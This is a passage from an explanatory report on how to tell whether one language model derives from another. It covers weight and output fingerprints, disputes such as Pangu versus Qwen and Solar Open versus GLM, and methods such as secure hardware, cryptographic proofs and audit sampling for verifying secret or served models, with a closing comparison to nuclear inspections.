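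*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a signature that needs only the order in which a model ranks tokens. A model's final layer makes most orders impossible. In a small example with seven tokens and an internal list of three numbers, only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders can occur. The paper proves that constructing a final layer to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for doing it. The proof does not rule out faking individual outputs in another way.

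This signature is even more fragile. After one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of 100 full rankings taken from the original model. Checking is also slower, at two to three minutes per attempt for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Comparing the evidence

The features that are hardest to forge are not always the hardest to erase. A signature that depends precisely on a model's final layer can be impossible to copy, but a small change to that layer removes it. General resemblance between two models' answers lasts longer, but it can arise by chance or through an accuser's choice of prompts. Evidence from the shuffled order of the training data lasts well and comes with a firm guarantee against false matches, but only if the developer kept honest records.

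| Evidence | Access needed | After ordinary changes | Against deliberate evasion | Resistance to forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Both models' weights | Strong, except after drastic changes such as pruning and long distillation | Good against rearranged weights if the test ignores them; otherwise uncertain | Strong if the developer deposited the base model's hash before the suspect existed |
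| Patterns in answers | Replies, preferably with token probabilities | Weak on LeafBench; better in LLMPrint's own experiments | Weak | Weak unless a neutral body chooses the prompts and controls |
| Memorized training order | Token probabilities and the base developer's records | Strong, even after trillions of further tokens in one case | Uncertain | Strong if the developer deposited the order in advance |
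| Inserted fingerprints | Replies and the developer's secret keys | Good after fine-tuning and quantization | Weak | Strong if a neutral body assigned the responses at random |
| Output-geometry signature | Probabilities for thousands of tokens and the base model's final layer | Lost when the final layer changes | Weak | Strong for secret models, none for open-weight ones |

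## How have real disputes over a model's origin been settled?

The best-known disputes over a language model's origin have mostly ended because a developer admitted reusing another model or opened its training records. Statistical comparisons started the disputes over Huawei's Pangu and Upstage's Solar Open but settled neither, and the Solar comparison was misleading.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, a three-person team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. China Daily reported that Chinese internet users noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had developed.

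The most damaging evidence was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient Chinese texts written on strips of bamboo. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor, said his team had scanned and labelled the slips itself and never published the data, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. He added that Llama3-V made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

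Shared mistakes are usually better evidence than shared correct answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two models misread the same ten characters, and each character has five equally likely misreadings. Independent models would match on all ten about once in 10 million cases (0.2¹⁰). Real misreadings are not equally likely, so an inspector would also need to know which mistakes other models make.

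The skill alone could not rule out distillation, since a model trained on MiniCPM's answers might pick up both its ability and its errors. But Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code of China's Model* reports that the two models also had the same structure and configuration file. BestHub describes two further experiments. In the first, MiniCPM's weights ran in Llama3-V's code after someone renamed the variables, which shows only that the designs matched. In the second, adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V, which suggests that the weights were copied.

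Both projects used Meta's Llama 3 as their language component, so a direct comparison of the weights would have shown some matches even if neither team had copied the other.

Nobody had to settle that point, because the students' apology left little to dispute. On 2 June they admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. That first statement conceded a similar design, but not copied weights. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that they apologised the next day for failing to credit the Chinese researchers. They also withdrew the model.

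### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, allege that Huawei "upcycled" the smaller model, meaning it copied parts of the network into several parallel experts and then continued training.

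Their test is the layer-by-layer profile of attention weights that later did well on LeafBench. Each layer has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each type, the tester does the following:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of the matrix's entries in every layer, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average.
2. Subtract the mean of these figures and divide by their own standard deviation, so that only the pattern across layers remains.
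3. If the two models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter series to fit the longer one.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two series.

Reordering a matrix's entries doesn't change their spread, and if all the weights are multiplied by a constant, the constant cancels in the second step. The method can also compare an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model.

Suppose Alder has four layers with spreads of 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.019, and Heron's are 0.021, 0.023, 0.031 and 0.037. The correlation is 0.99. But Birch, an unrelated model whose spread rises in equal steps from 0.030 to 0.060, also has a correlation of 0.99 with Alder. The measure reduces each matrix to a single number, and two models can easily share a general trend from the first layer to the last.

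The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. But pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9, so Pangu's average was only slightly higher than two models from the same company could reach.

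Yoon and colleagues also checked their method on several known derivatives. NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1-70B had almost the same profile as its base, and so did an upcycled Qwen model, which is closer to what they accused Huawei of doing. These examples show that the method can recognise derived models, but not how often it wrongly matches unrelated ones. Tong and colleagues later found a false match that scored 0.950, higher than Pangu's score. It involved small models, though, and Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might not work below a billion parameters.

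The accusers then compared other parts of the models, according to *LLM-Fingerprint* (sweetsky123), an archived copy of their page. One comparison involved the biases, numbers that a model adds after multiplying by its attention weights. Early Qwen generations used biases in an unusual way, and Pangu's showed a similar pattern, including a spike in the first layers. The accusers concede that one or two overlaps could be coincidences but argue that Pangu had too many. This argument is reasonable only if the overlaps are independent. Two companies that adopt the same published design and similar training settings may end up with several overlaps at once.

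#### Huawei's denial

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab cited its own architectural innovations and called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The claim about the chips made the accusation more serious, because Huawei wanted to show that developers could train competitive models without American chips.

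Another clue was a line in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said it had used some open-source code and had labelled and licensed it properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. That explains the notice, since a company can run its own weights with someone else's code, but it does not explain similar weights. The published accounts of Huawei's statement mention no training logs or intermediate copies of the model.

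The accusers also had weaknesses. They were effectively anonymous, and their original page disappeared from GitHub. Their reference list credits ProFLingo, the earlier method by Jin and colleagues, to the wrong people. They also cited messages from self-described Huawei insiders but acknowledged they could not verify who sent them.

#### A stronger test

In August 2025, a researcher at Tsinghua University published a more convincing comparison in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025). The paper compares the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have different vocabularies but share 101,486 tokens. Qwen2.5-14B stores 5,120 numbers for each of these tokens.

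The method looks for the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. If Huawei trained Pangu independently, the best rotation should mix all the positions together in an arbitrary way. If Pangu inherited the lists, each position in one model should mostly correspond to one position in the other. The score c measures how close the rotation comes to such a one-to-one reordering, with a maximum of n, the number of positions. Zhang estimates the p-value as

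p ≲ n! × exp(−c²/2)

where n! is the number of possible reorderings. Multiplying by it allows for the fact that the method picks the reordering that fits best.

By this formula, scores up to about 280 could be due to chance. Pangu scored 3,862 out of 5,120, which gives a p-value below 10⁻³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Zhang warns that the real p-value is much larger, because the formula assumes perfect precision and computers round numbers. But rounding could hardly explain a score almost 14 times the chance level.

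The controls were also better than in the first paper. Zhang found no match between Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. He also trained four small models using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even when trained on different data, but sharing only the data did not produce a match. Similar training text therefore seems unlikely to explain the Pangu result.

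The matching positions were in a different order in the two models, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's account. Ordinary training doesn't reorder them, so if Pangu inherited these weights, somebody probably shuffled them deliberately. Comparing the weights by plain cosine similarity would then have missed the connection.

Zhang used release dates to establish which model came first. Pangu appeared about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B, and he concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. The statistical evidence is strong, with a very small p-value, but Huawei did not accept it and no neutral body ruled on the question. Training records could still support or contradict Huawei's denial, but without them outsiders have only the statistical evidence and the denial to judge by.

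### Solar Open and South Korea's from-scratch rule

In 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT selected five teams to develop large AI models for a national programme. The government wanted models that did not depend on foreign ones, so a team that had secretly fine-tuned a Chinese model could lose its place and its public support.

Upstage, a start-up in Seoul, entered Solar Open 100B. Around New Year 2026, the head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, accused Upstage of deriving the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage denied this and said it had trained the model from scratch (Park, 2026).

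#### Why the normalisation weights matched

Sionic had compared the two models' normalisation weights, the learned factors that each layer uses to scale its internal values. These factors normally start at 1 and stay positive, so raw cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether two lists of them are related.

Take the factors (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) in one model and (1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9) in another. The two models have learned entirely different adjustments, yet the cosine similarity is 4.00/4.02, or 0.995. For long unrelated lists with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected value is roughly

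m² / (m² + s²)

If two models' normalisation weights are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity will be about 0.96, compared with nearly 0 for ordinary weights centred on zero. Judging normalisation weights by the standards for ordinary weights will therefore make almost any two models look as if one was copied from the other.

Subtracting the mean from each list before comparing them solves this problem, and the correlation in the small example is then exactly 0. *solar vs glm*, a copy of Sionic's analysis, reports a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT, which derives from GLM, and about 0.02 for Phi, an independent model. It contrasts these figures with the Solar result and concludes that normalisation weights alone are not enough to determine whether one model derives from another. It recommends HuRef and REEF instead.

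Normalisation weights are weak evidence for other reasons too. They make up less than a thousandth of one percent of a 100-billion-parameter model. A developer can also easily change them without changing the model's answers, by moving the factors into the next weight matrix and setting them all back to 1. Yoon and colleagues left them out of their main test of Pangu for that reason, although the accusers' page later listed them as supporting evidence.

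#### The training records

Upstage held a public verification session on 2 January and presented training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The head of Sionic apologised the next day for not checking the claim more carefully.

Records like these can show directly whether a model was trained from scratch. A model with random weights spreads its guesses roughly evenly across its whole vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens its average error starts at about ln(100,000), or 11.5, and then falls steeply. A run that began with trained weights would normally start much lower, perhaps around 2 or 3. If the model was trained from scratch, the saved copies should also show the weights moving away from random values in a way that fits the log.

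A dishonest company could invent a log, but a consistent set of checkpoints would be much harder to fake. An inspector could rerun a short stretch of training between two checkpoints and compare the result with the later one to see whether the weights roughly match, an approach that Choi and colleagues have studied. Upstage faced a sceptical audience rather than such an inspection, and its records were convincing partly because the original accusation had little evidence behind it.

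#### How the government judged the entrants

On 15 January, the ministry announced that Upstage, LG AI Research and SK Telecom had passed its first evaluation and that Naver Cloud and NC AI had not. Naver's model used a vision encoder (the component that turns images into numbers for the language model) with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver had acknowledged this and defended it as a normal engineering choice.

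The ministry disagreed. It accepted that developers could use open-source technology, but said they had to at least reset the weights and do the training themselves. An entrant could therefore use a published architecture, but not the trained weights released with it.

This is stricter than a rule based on shares of computation, because one inherited component can disqualify a system whose language model is original. It is also easier to apply in some ways, since the ministry did not have to decide how much retraining makes a borrowed component new. Naver acknowledged where the encoder came from, so nobody had to prove it. If a company denied borrowing anything, an inspector would have to test each component separately, because a small borrowed part could easily go unnoticed in a single score for the whole model.

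### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

People discovered without fingerprinting that Cursor's coding model Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Soon after Composer 2's release in March 2026, a user reportedly found the base model's name in a web address that Cursor's software used to request answers, and posted it on X. Another user asked about this in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a discussion on Cursor's own forum.

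The user also asked why Cursor hadn't credited Kimi, which the model's licence can require. Companies must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if their products have more than 100 million monthly users or bring in more than $20 million a month. This requirement also covers products built on derivative works, so retraining the model would not remove it.

Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed it for an explanation, according to eWeek. A leaked name prompted the question, but it would have been weaker evidence if Cursor had denied the connection. Engineers sometimes leave old labels in place after replacing a model, and a label doesn't show how the company produced the weights.

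Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, and this time the origin was public from the start. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reported that day that Cursor had used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and that its own training accounted for 85 percent of the total computation. If so, Cursor used almost six times as much computation as Moonshot had used to train the base. An outsider would have struggled to establish either the base model or Cursor's share of the computation from the model's answers.

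### Admissions, records and missing baselines

| Dispute | What raised suspicion | What settled it | How statistical tests fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V and MiniCPM | Matching code, a rare skill and shared mistakes | The developers' apology | The developers conceded without one |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B | Similar profiles of attention weights | Still disputed | The first test was suggestive and a later one much stronger |
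| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Similar normalisation weights | Training records and the accuser's apology | The first comparison gave a false alarm |
| Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 | A leaked model name | Cursor's confirmation | Nobody needed one |

Two of the four disputes ended with an admission and one with training records. The fourth had neither and is still open, even though it produced the strongest statistical result. Four cases are too few for a general rule, and developers probably confess less readily than these cases suggest. The students and Cursor faced embarrassment and perhaps a licence claim. A government accused of breaking an arms control agreement would have much more to lose, and it would presumably remove stray names and copyright notices before anyone looked.

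The tests caused trouble mainly because nobody had agreed beforehand what score to expect from unrelated models. In the Solar dispute, people saw that unrelated models also had high cosine scores, which undercut a result that had looked like proof. In the Pangu dispute, twelve models were too few to show how often a score of 0.927 might occur by chance. Zhang found a similar problem with REEF, which gave a score above 0.8 to some early layers of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models with no known connection.

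Later work has used larger sets of comparisons. *AWM* presents a weight test checked on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. This is a clear improvement, but even if the test made no errors on the 90 unrelated pairs, its false-match rate could still be about 3 percent.

Outsiders could repeat or refute these claims within days because anyone could download the weights of Pangu, Solar Open and the models they supposedly came from. Cursor has not published Composer 2's weights. If it had denied using Kimi, its critics would have had to rely on the model's answers or persuade Cursor to let somebody examine the weights.

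## Can inspectors test secret weights and confirm they are the ones in use?

A state with a secret model will not hand its weights to a rival for testing. Even if inspectors test a set of weights, the state could be running a different model for its users. Methods exist for both problems, but many are prototypes, and they only work on systems that inspectors know about.

### What the answer itself can reveal

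Suppose Alder and Heron are both secret and belong to rival states. The inspector wants to know whether Heron derives from Alder, and neither state wants the other to learn anything else.

Even a perfectly secure computer would leak Heron's weights if it let the inspector run any comparison she chose. Suppose she can submit any file as the base model and receive its exact cosine similarity to Heron's weights. She submits a file in which the first number is 1 and the rest are zero. The result is Heron's first weight divided by the Euclidean norm of all its weights. By repeating this for each position, she could recover every weight up to a common factor.

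The two states should therefore agree in advance on which files to compare and which test to use, and release only "match" or "no match", as an information barrier does in a warhead inspection. Each comparison then reveals at most one bit. Layer-by-layer results help to expose a partly borrowed model but would reveal more, so the states would have to agree on how much detail to release.

### A neutral facility

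In the simplest arrangement, both states bring encrypted copies of their weights to a building whose computers they have both examined. The computers decrypt the files, run the agreed program and display the answer. Staff then destroy the drives while both states watch. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre of this kind for private computations. They think states could verify rules about data centre computation within a few years if they made a serious effort.

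The comparison would need little storage or computing power. A model with 2 trillion weights takes up 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so both files would fit on a few ordinary drives. For two models the size of Llama 2-7B, the matching test by Zhu and colleagues takes about 1.6×10¹³ multiplications (11,008² × 4,096 × 32), roughly as many as Llama 2-7B does to process 2,400 tokens.

Security is the hard part, because each state must be confident that the other has not hidden a transmitter or storage device in the equipment, and a leak of the weights would be permanent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and expect it to need years of research. Nobody appears to have demonstrated such a facility with a large model.

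### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia has built the feature into its recent AI chips. An inspection would work roughly as follows:

1. The chip loads the agreed program and calculates a hash of it.
2. It signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer put in the chip.
3. Both states check the signature, which shows that a genuine chip is running the agreed program.
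4. Each state sends that chip the key to decrypt its weights.
5. The program compares the weights and releases only the answer.

The slowdown is modest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the speed of Llama 3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3 percent. With a single request, it reduced output by 15 percent. The experiment measured an ordinary chat service, not a comparison of weights, and it does not show the overhead for a frontier model that runs on many chips.

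This approach replaces trust in the operator with trust in the manufacturer. Nvidia is an American company, so a Chinese developer would have to believe that no US agency could obtain the keys or exploit a flaw in the chip. If the chips were in China, the United States would worry that engineers there could take them apart. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The technique looks more suitable for a company that wants to reassure a regulator than for two rival governments, unless the chips are in a building that both governments guard.

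### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a long calculation without repeating it. A simple example uses matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation. Suppose a layer multiplies the matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest operator reports 51 instead of 50.

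The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 5). She multiplies B by r to get (45, 61), then multiplies A by (45, 61) to get (167, 379). The operator's claimed product times r gives (167, 384), which exposes the error. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If she draws each number from 2 billion possibilities, the chance of missing this error is 1 in 2 billion.

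In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator commits to the weights in advance and answers random challenges about them without revealing A or B.

Anthropic's FlashProve is among the largest demonstrations. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that it hides the weights and has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary service needs to process the same prompt.

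Proofs that take less computation tend to reveal more about the weights. Solberg's own system proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only a sample of the calculation. Verification takes 12 milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of sampled proofs on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

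Committing to the weights also takes time, though the developer does it only once per file. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, committing to a model with 2 trillion parameters would take about three days.

These demonstrations prove that a model gave a certain answer, not that it derives from another model. Two proposals come closer to proving descent. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a developer produced a model by applying a stated training program to a public starting model. *ZKPROV* (2025) includes a proof that a secret list of weight changes turns the base model into the fine-tuned one. But such a list exists for any two models of the same shape, so an inspector would also need proof that the changes were small.

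A company that claims an exemption for building on an open-weight model can produce a proof like this alone, because it has both files. If Alder and Heron are both secret, no single party has both files, so nobody can produce an ordinary proof. The states would then need a neutral facility, secure hardware or a more complicated protocol for computing jointly on encrypted data.

| Approach | What the inspector learns | Cost for a large model | Largest demonstration described here |
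|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral facility | The agreed answer | Little computation, but a building and computers that both states trust | None |
| Secure hardware | The agreed answer and a signed hash of the program | 3 to 15 percent lower throughput in a test with a small model | 8 billion parameters, running a chat service |
| Cryptographic proof | The proven statement, plus parts of the weights in some cheaper designs | Dozens of times the ordinary computation | 401 billion parameters, proving answers |

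For a dispute between states, a neutral facility seems the most practical of the three, because the computation is easy and physical access can make up for weaknesses in the chips.

### What a hash can identify

After the comparison, the inspector knows whether a particular file derives from Alder, but she still has to show that this file is the one in use. She can start by having the operator publish the file's hash.

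For a common type of 256-bit hash, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, so an operator who publishes the hash of Heron's weights cannot later substitute another file without detection. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, but anyone who already has a copy of them can confirm that the copy matches the hash.

The operator can also commit to the file in pieces, using a Merkle tree. It splits a 4-terabyte file into 4 million blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. To prove that one block belongs to the committed file, the operator shows the block and 22 other hashes, which take up about 700 bytes.

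A hash of a model's weights identifies only an exact copy, because any edit changes the hash completely. Fine-tuning, quantization and reordering the hidden units all produce an unrelated hash. An inspector who searches for a stolen model's hash will therefore miss even its most obvious derivatives.

An inspector can use hashes to track declared changes. If the operator says it serves a quantized version of the tested file, she can have the facility repeat the quantization and compare the result's hash with that of the served version. The facility must use exactly the same software and settings as the original quantization, because a single difference in rounding would change the hash.

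### Testing what an interface serves

Secure hardware could in principle sign a hash of the weights each time it serves an answer. Without such hardware, the inspector has to judge from the answers whether the declared weights produced them. Customers have a similar problem, because a service can save money by replacing the advertised model with a cheaper one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early method for checking whether a service is running a particular model. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same character or token. If the service is running the same model, its replies should match the copy's at about as many positions as two replies from the same source match each other.

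Suppose two replies from the service agree on 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the trusted copy. A reply from the service and one from the copy agree on only 9. The test statistic is

12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

The measured difference between the two sets of replies would be close to zero if both came from the same model. The tester gets a p-value by reshuffling the replies between the two sets.

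With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test typically detected 77 percent of models altered by quantization or watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. These companies may not have swapped the model, since quantization or a mistake in the sampling settings could also explain the result.

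A dishonest operator can defeat the test by cheating only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues swapped 20 percent of a model's replies for those of a quantized copy, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service. They also point out that an operator can learn to recognise audit prompts and answer those with the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, therefore cautions that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest.

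*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for partial substitution. The test scores how improbable each reply is under the advertised model. Honest services use different settings, so it first adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies, then counts those whose scores are still unusually high. The false-alarm rate was at most 7 percent on 26 honest services.

The detection rate depended heavily on which model was substituted. When another model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the test always or nearly always caught models from a different family. For an earlier release of Qwen, the detection rate ranged from zero to 69 percent, depending on who ran the model and how long the replies were. In the worst case, the test caught the earlier release at most 7 percent of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests.

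An inspector looking for a forbidden model should find it fairly easy to catch an operator who declares a harmless model and serves an unrelated one. But an operator who declares an old version of Heron and serves a new one may pass the inspection, which matters if the new version contains weights from Alder and the old one doesn't.

### Recomputing the outputs

If the inspector can run the declared weights, she can check individual answers instead of comparing averages. But simply rerunning a prompt doesn't give exact matches, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large Qwen model gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even with random sampling turned off.

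Their method requires the service and the inspector to use the same random seed, a number that determines all the random choices. For each possible token, the software calculates

z = ℓ + T × g

where ℓ is the model's score for the token, T is the sampling temperature, and g is random noise generated from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest z.

Suppose Heron's scores are 2.0 for "tiger" and 1.8 for "wolf", the noise is 0.1 and 0.6, and T is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so Heron should answer "wolf". If the service answered "tiger", the gap is 0.3. Rounding occasionally causes a small gap, but a wrong model or seed causes larger and more frequent ones. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens.

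With a shared seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the service was honest. The table shows how much text the inspector needs to detect some common deviations. All rows except the last come from comparisons on the same or similar hardware.

| Deviation | Text needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 300 tokens | AUC above 0.999 |
| Stored intermediate values quantized to 8 bits | Typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Reliable detection |
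| Weights quantized to 4 bits, using saved activations | 2 tokens | AUC above 0.999 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware | 10,000 tokens | No reliable detection with the basic score |

The method in the third row requires the service to save a compressed record of the model's activations. This makes the test more sensitive, but an operator could still write the answer with another model, then run the declared model over the finished text to create a valid record. Checking the tokens against the seed prevents this, because the declared model would have had to choose those same tokens.

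Karvonen and colleagues note that the verifier needs the weights, so outsiders cannot use the method on a closed model. An inspector could run it in the neutral facility used for the original comparison. This would take little compute, since a model can process finished text several times faster than it can write new text.

Song proposes replacing the facility with zero-knowledge proofs, which the operator would produce for a random sample of its ordinary calculations. The design can cover hidden system prompts and hidden reasoning as well as the weights. However, by default it allows an operator to replace just under half of the tokens or skip just under half of the computation. In an experiment with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took 450 seconds.

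### One inspection, from commitment to comparison

Suppose a treaty forbids systems derived from Alder, and Heron's operator says that Heron complies. An inspection could combine these methods:

1. The operator publishes hashes of Heron's weights and software, along with its sampling rule and a commitment to a secret number that generates the seeds.
2. The facility checks that the file it receives matches the hash, compares the file with Alder and reports no match.
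3. As the service runs, the operator logs every prompt, system prompt, seed and reply. It publishes a hash of the log every hour.
4. After each hash appears, the inspector and the operator jointly draw random numbers to select n entries. Neither can control the result.
5. The facility reruns the selected requests on the tested file and compares the tokens.
6. The inspector also sends prompts from ordinary accounts and later checks that they appear in the log with the replies she received.

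The order of these steps matters because if the operator knew which requests the facility would check, it could answer only those with Heron. The sixth step is there because the operator might leave dishonest replies out of the log.

If the operator substitutes another model in a share s of the logged requests, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

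| Share substituted | 50 checks | 300 checks | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 44 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 95.1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed does not depend on how many requests the service handles, so 459 would be enough for a service with a billion users. But they would only rule out substitution on a fairly large scale. An operator that used a forbidden model for one military customer, in one request out of a million, would almost certainly escape detection.

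The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every substitution in her sample. If she recognises only a fraction q of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ. With s at 1 percent and 459 checks, that chance falls from 99 to 90 percent when q is one half. The assumption can fail badly, as it did in experiments by Mei and colleagues. By the formula, 200 requests with 10 percent substitution would almost certainly include a substituted reply, yet their test never flagged one version of the earlier Qwen release.

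The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 1 percent of honest replies looked suspicious, at least one false alarm would be almost certain in 459 checks. The inspector should therefore combine the evidence from many replies, as Karvonen and colleagues do, instead of making an accusation based on one. Their main experiments covered quantization, wrong settings and software faults, so the error rates for detecting that one frontier model has replaced another still need to be measured.

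Finally, the operator must not be able to repeat the draw. An operator that had substituted half of its requests would pass seven checks about once in 128 attempts. If the log's hash determined the selection, the operator could try different versions of the log until one passed. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts and therefore uses 105 samples for each type of check where seven might seem enough. Drawing the numbers jointly after the operator has published the hash avoids this problem.

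### Systems that inspectors don't know about

All of these checks start from a declared system. If a state secretly runs a second system, that system's requests never enter the log, and even perfect results for Heron provide no evidence about it.

A secret system could run on little hardware. A model with 2 trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte when quantized to 4 bits per weight, which fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Two standard eight-chip servers could therefore run a copy, though not for many users at once. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a state that stole a finished model would have much less hardware to hide than one that trained its own.

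Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to find. They think inspectors would do better to track AI chips from the factory, because few companies can make them. Tracking would require an accurate count of existing chips and a way to prevent smuggling. They also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, who might reveal a system that technical tests would miss.

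## How do nuclear and chemical inspectors establish origin?

Nuclear and chemical inspectors establish origin by comparing a material's isotopes or impurities with samples from its suspected source. These traces are much harder to remove than a computer file, but the inspectors' conclusions have often been less certain than those from a good comparison of model weights.

### Swipe samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states with civilian nuclear programmes aren't using them to make weapons. Its inspectors pay close attention to enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on. Most power reactors need uranium with less than 5 percent, and weapons typically use around 90 percent. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or above.

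Any plant that handles uranium spreads microscopic particles of it. Every process releases a little material, however well sealed the equipment is, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*. Inspectors first used this in Iraq in the 1990s, after bombing had destroyed a nuclear facility and made normal sampling impossible. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* reports that they wiped objects from the site with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched.

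Inspectors now carry sealed kits with gloves and cotton squares, and use the squares to wipe surfaces at several places in a facility. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria removes all information about the country and location, screens the swipes and sends them to laboratories in member states, so a laboratory in a rival state doesn't know which country they came from. The IAEA laboratory also mixes in control samples to check the other laboratories' accuracy.

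The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* describes two kinds of analysis. Bulk analysis gives an average for the whole swipe, while particle analysis measures single particles. If a swipe picks up 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are natural and one is enriched to 54 percent, the average enrichment is only 0.77 percent, which would not reveal the highly enriched uranium. Measuring the particles one at a time could find the enriched one. At the Joint Research Centre's laboratory in Karlsruhe, an instrument locates uranium particles among millions of dust particles, estimates their enrichment, and then measures all the uranium isotopes in individual particles.

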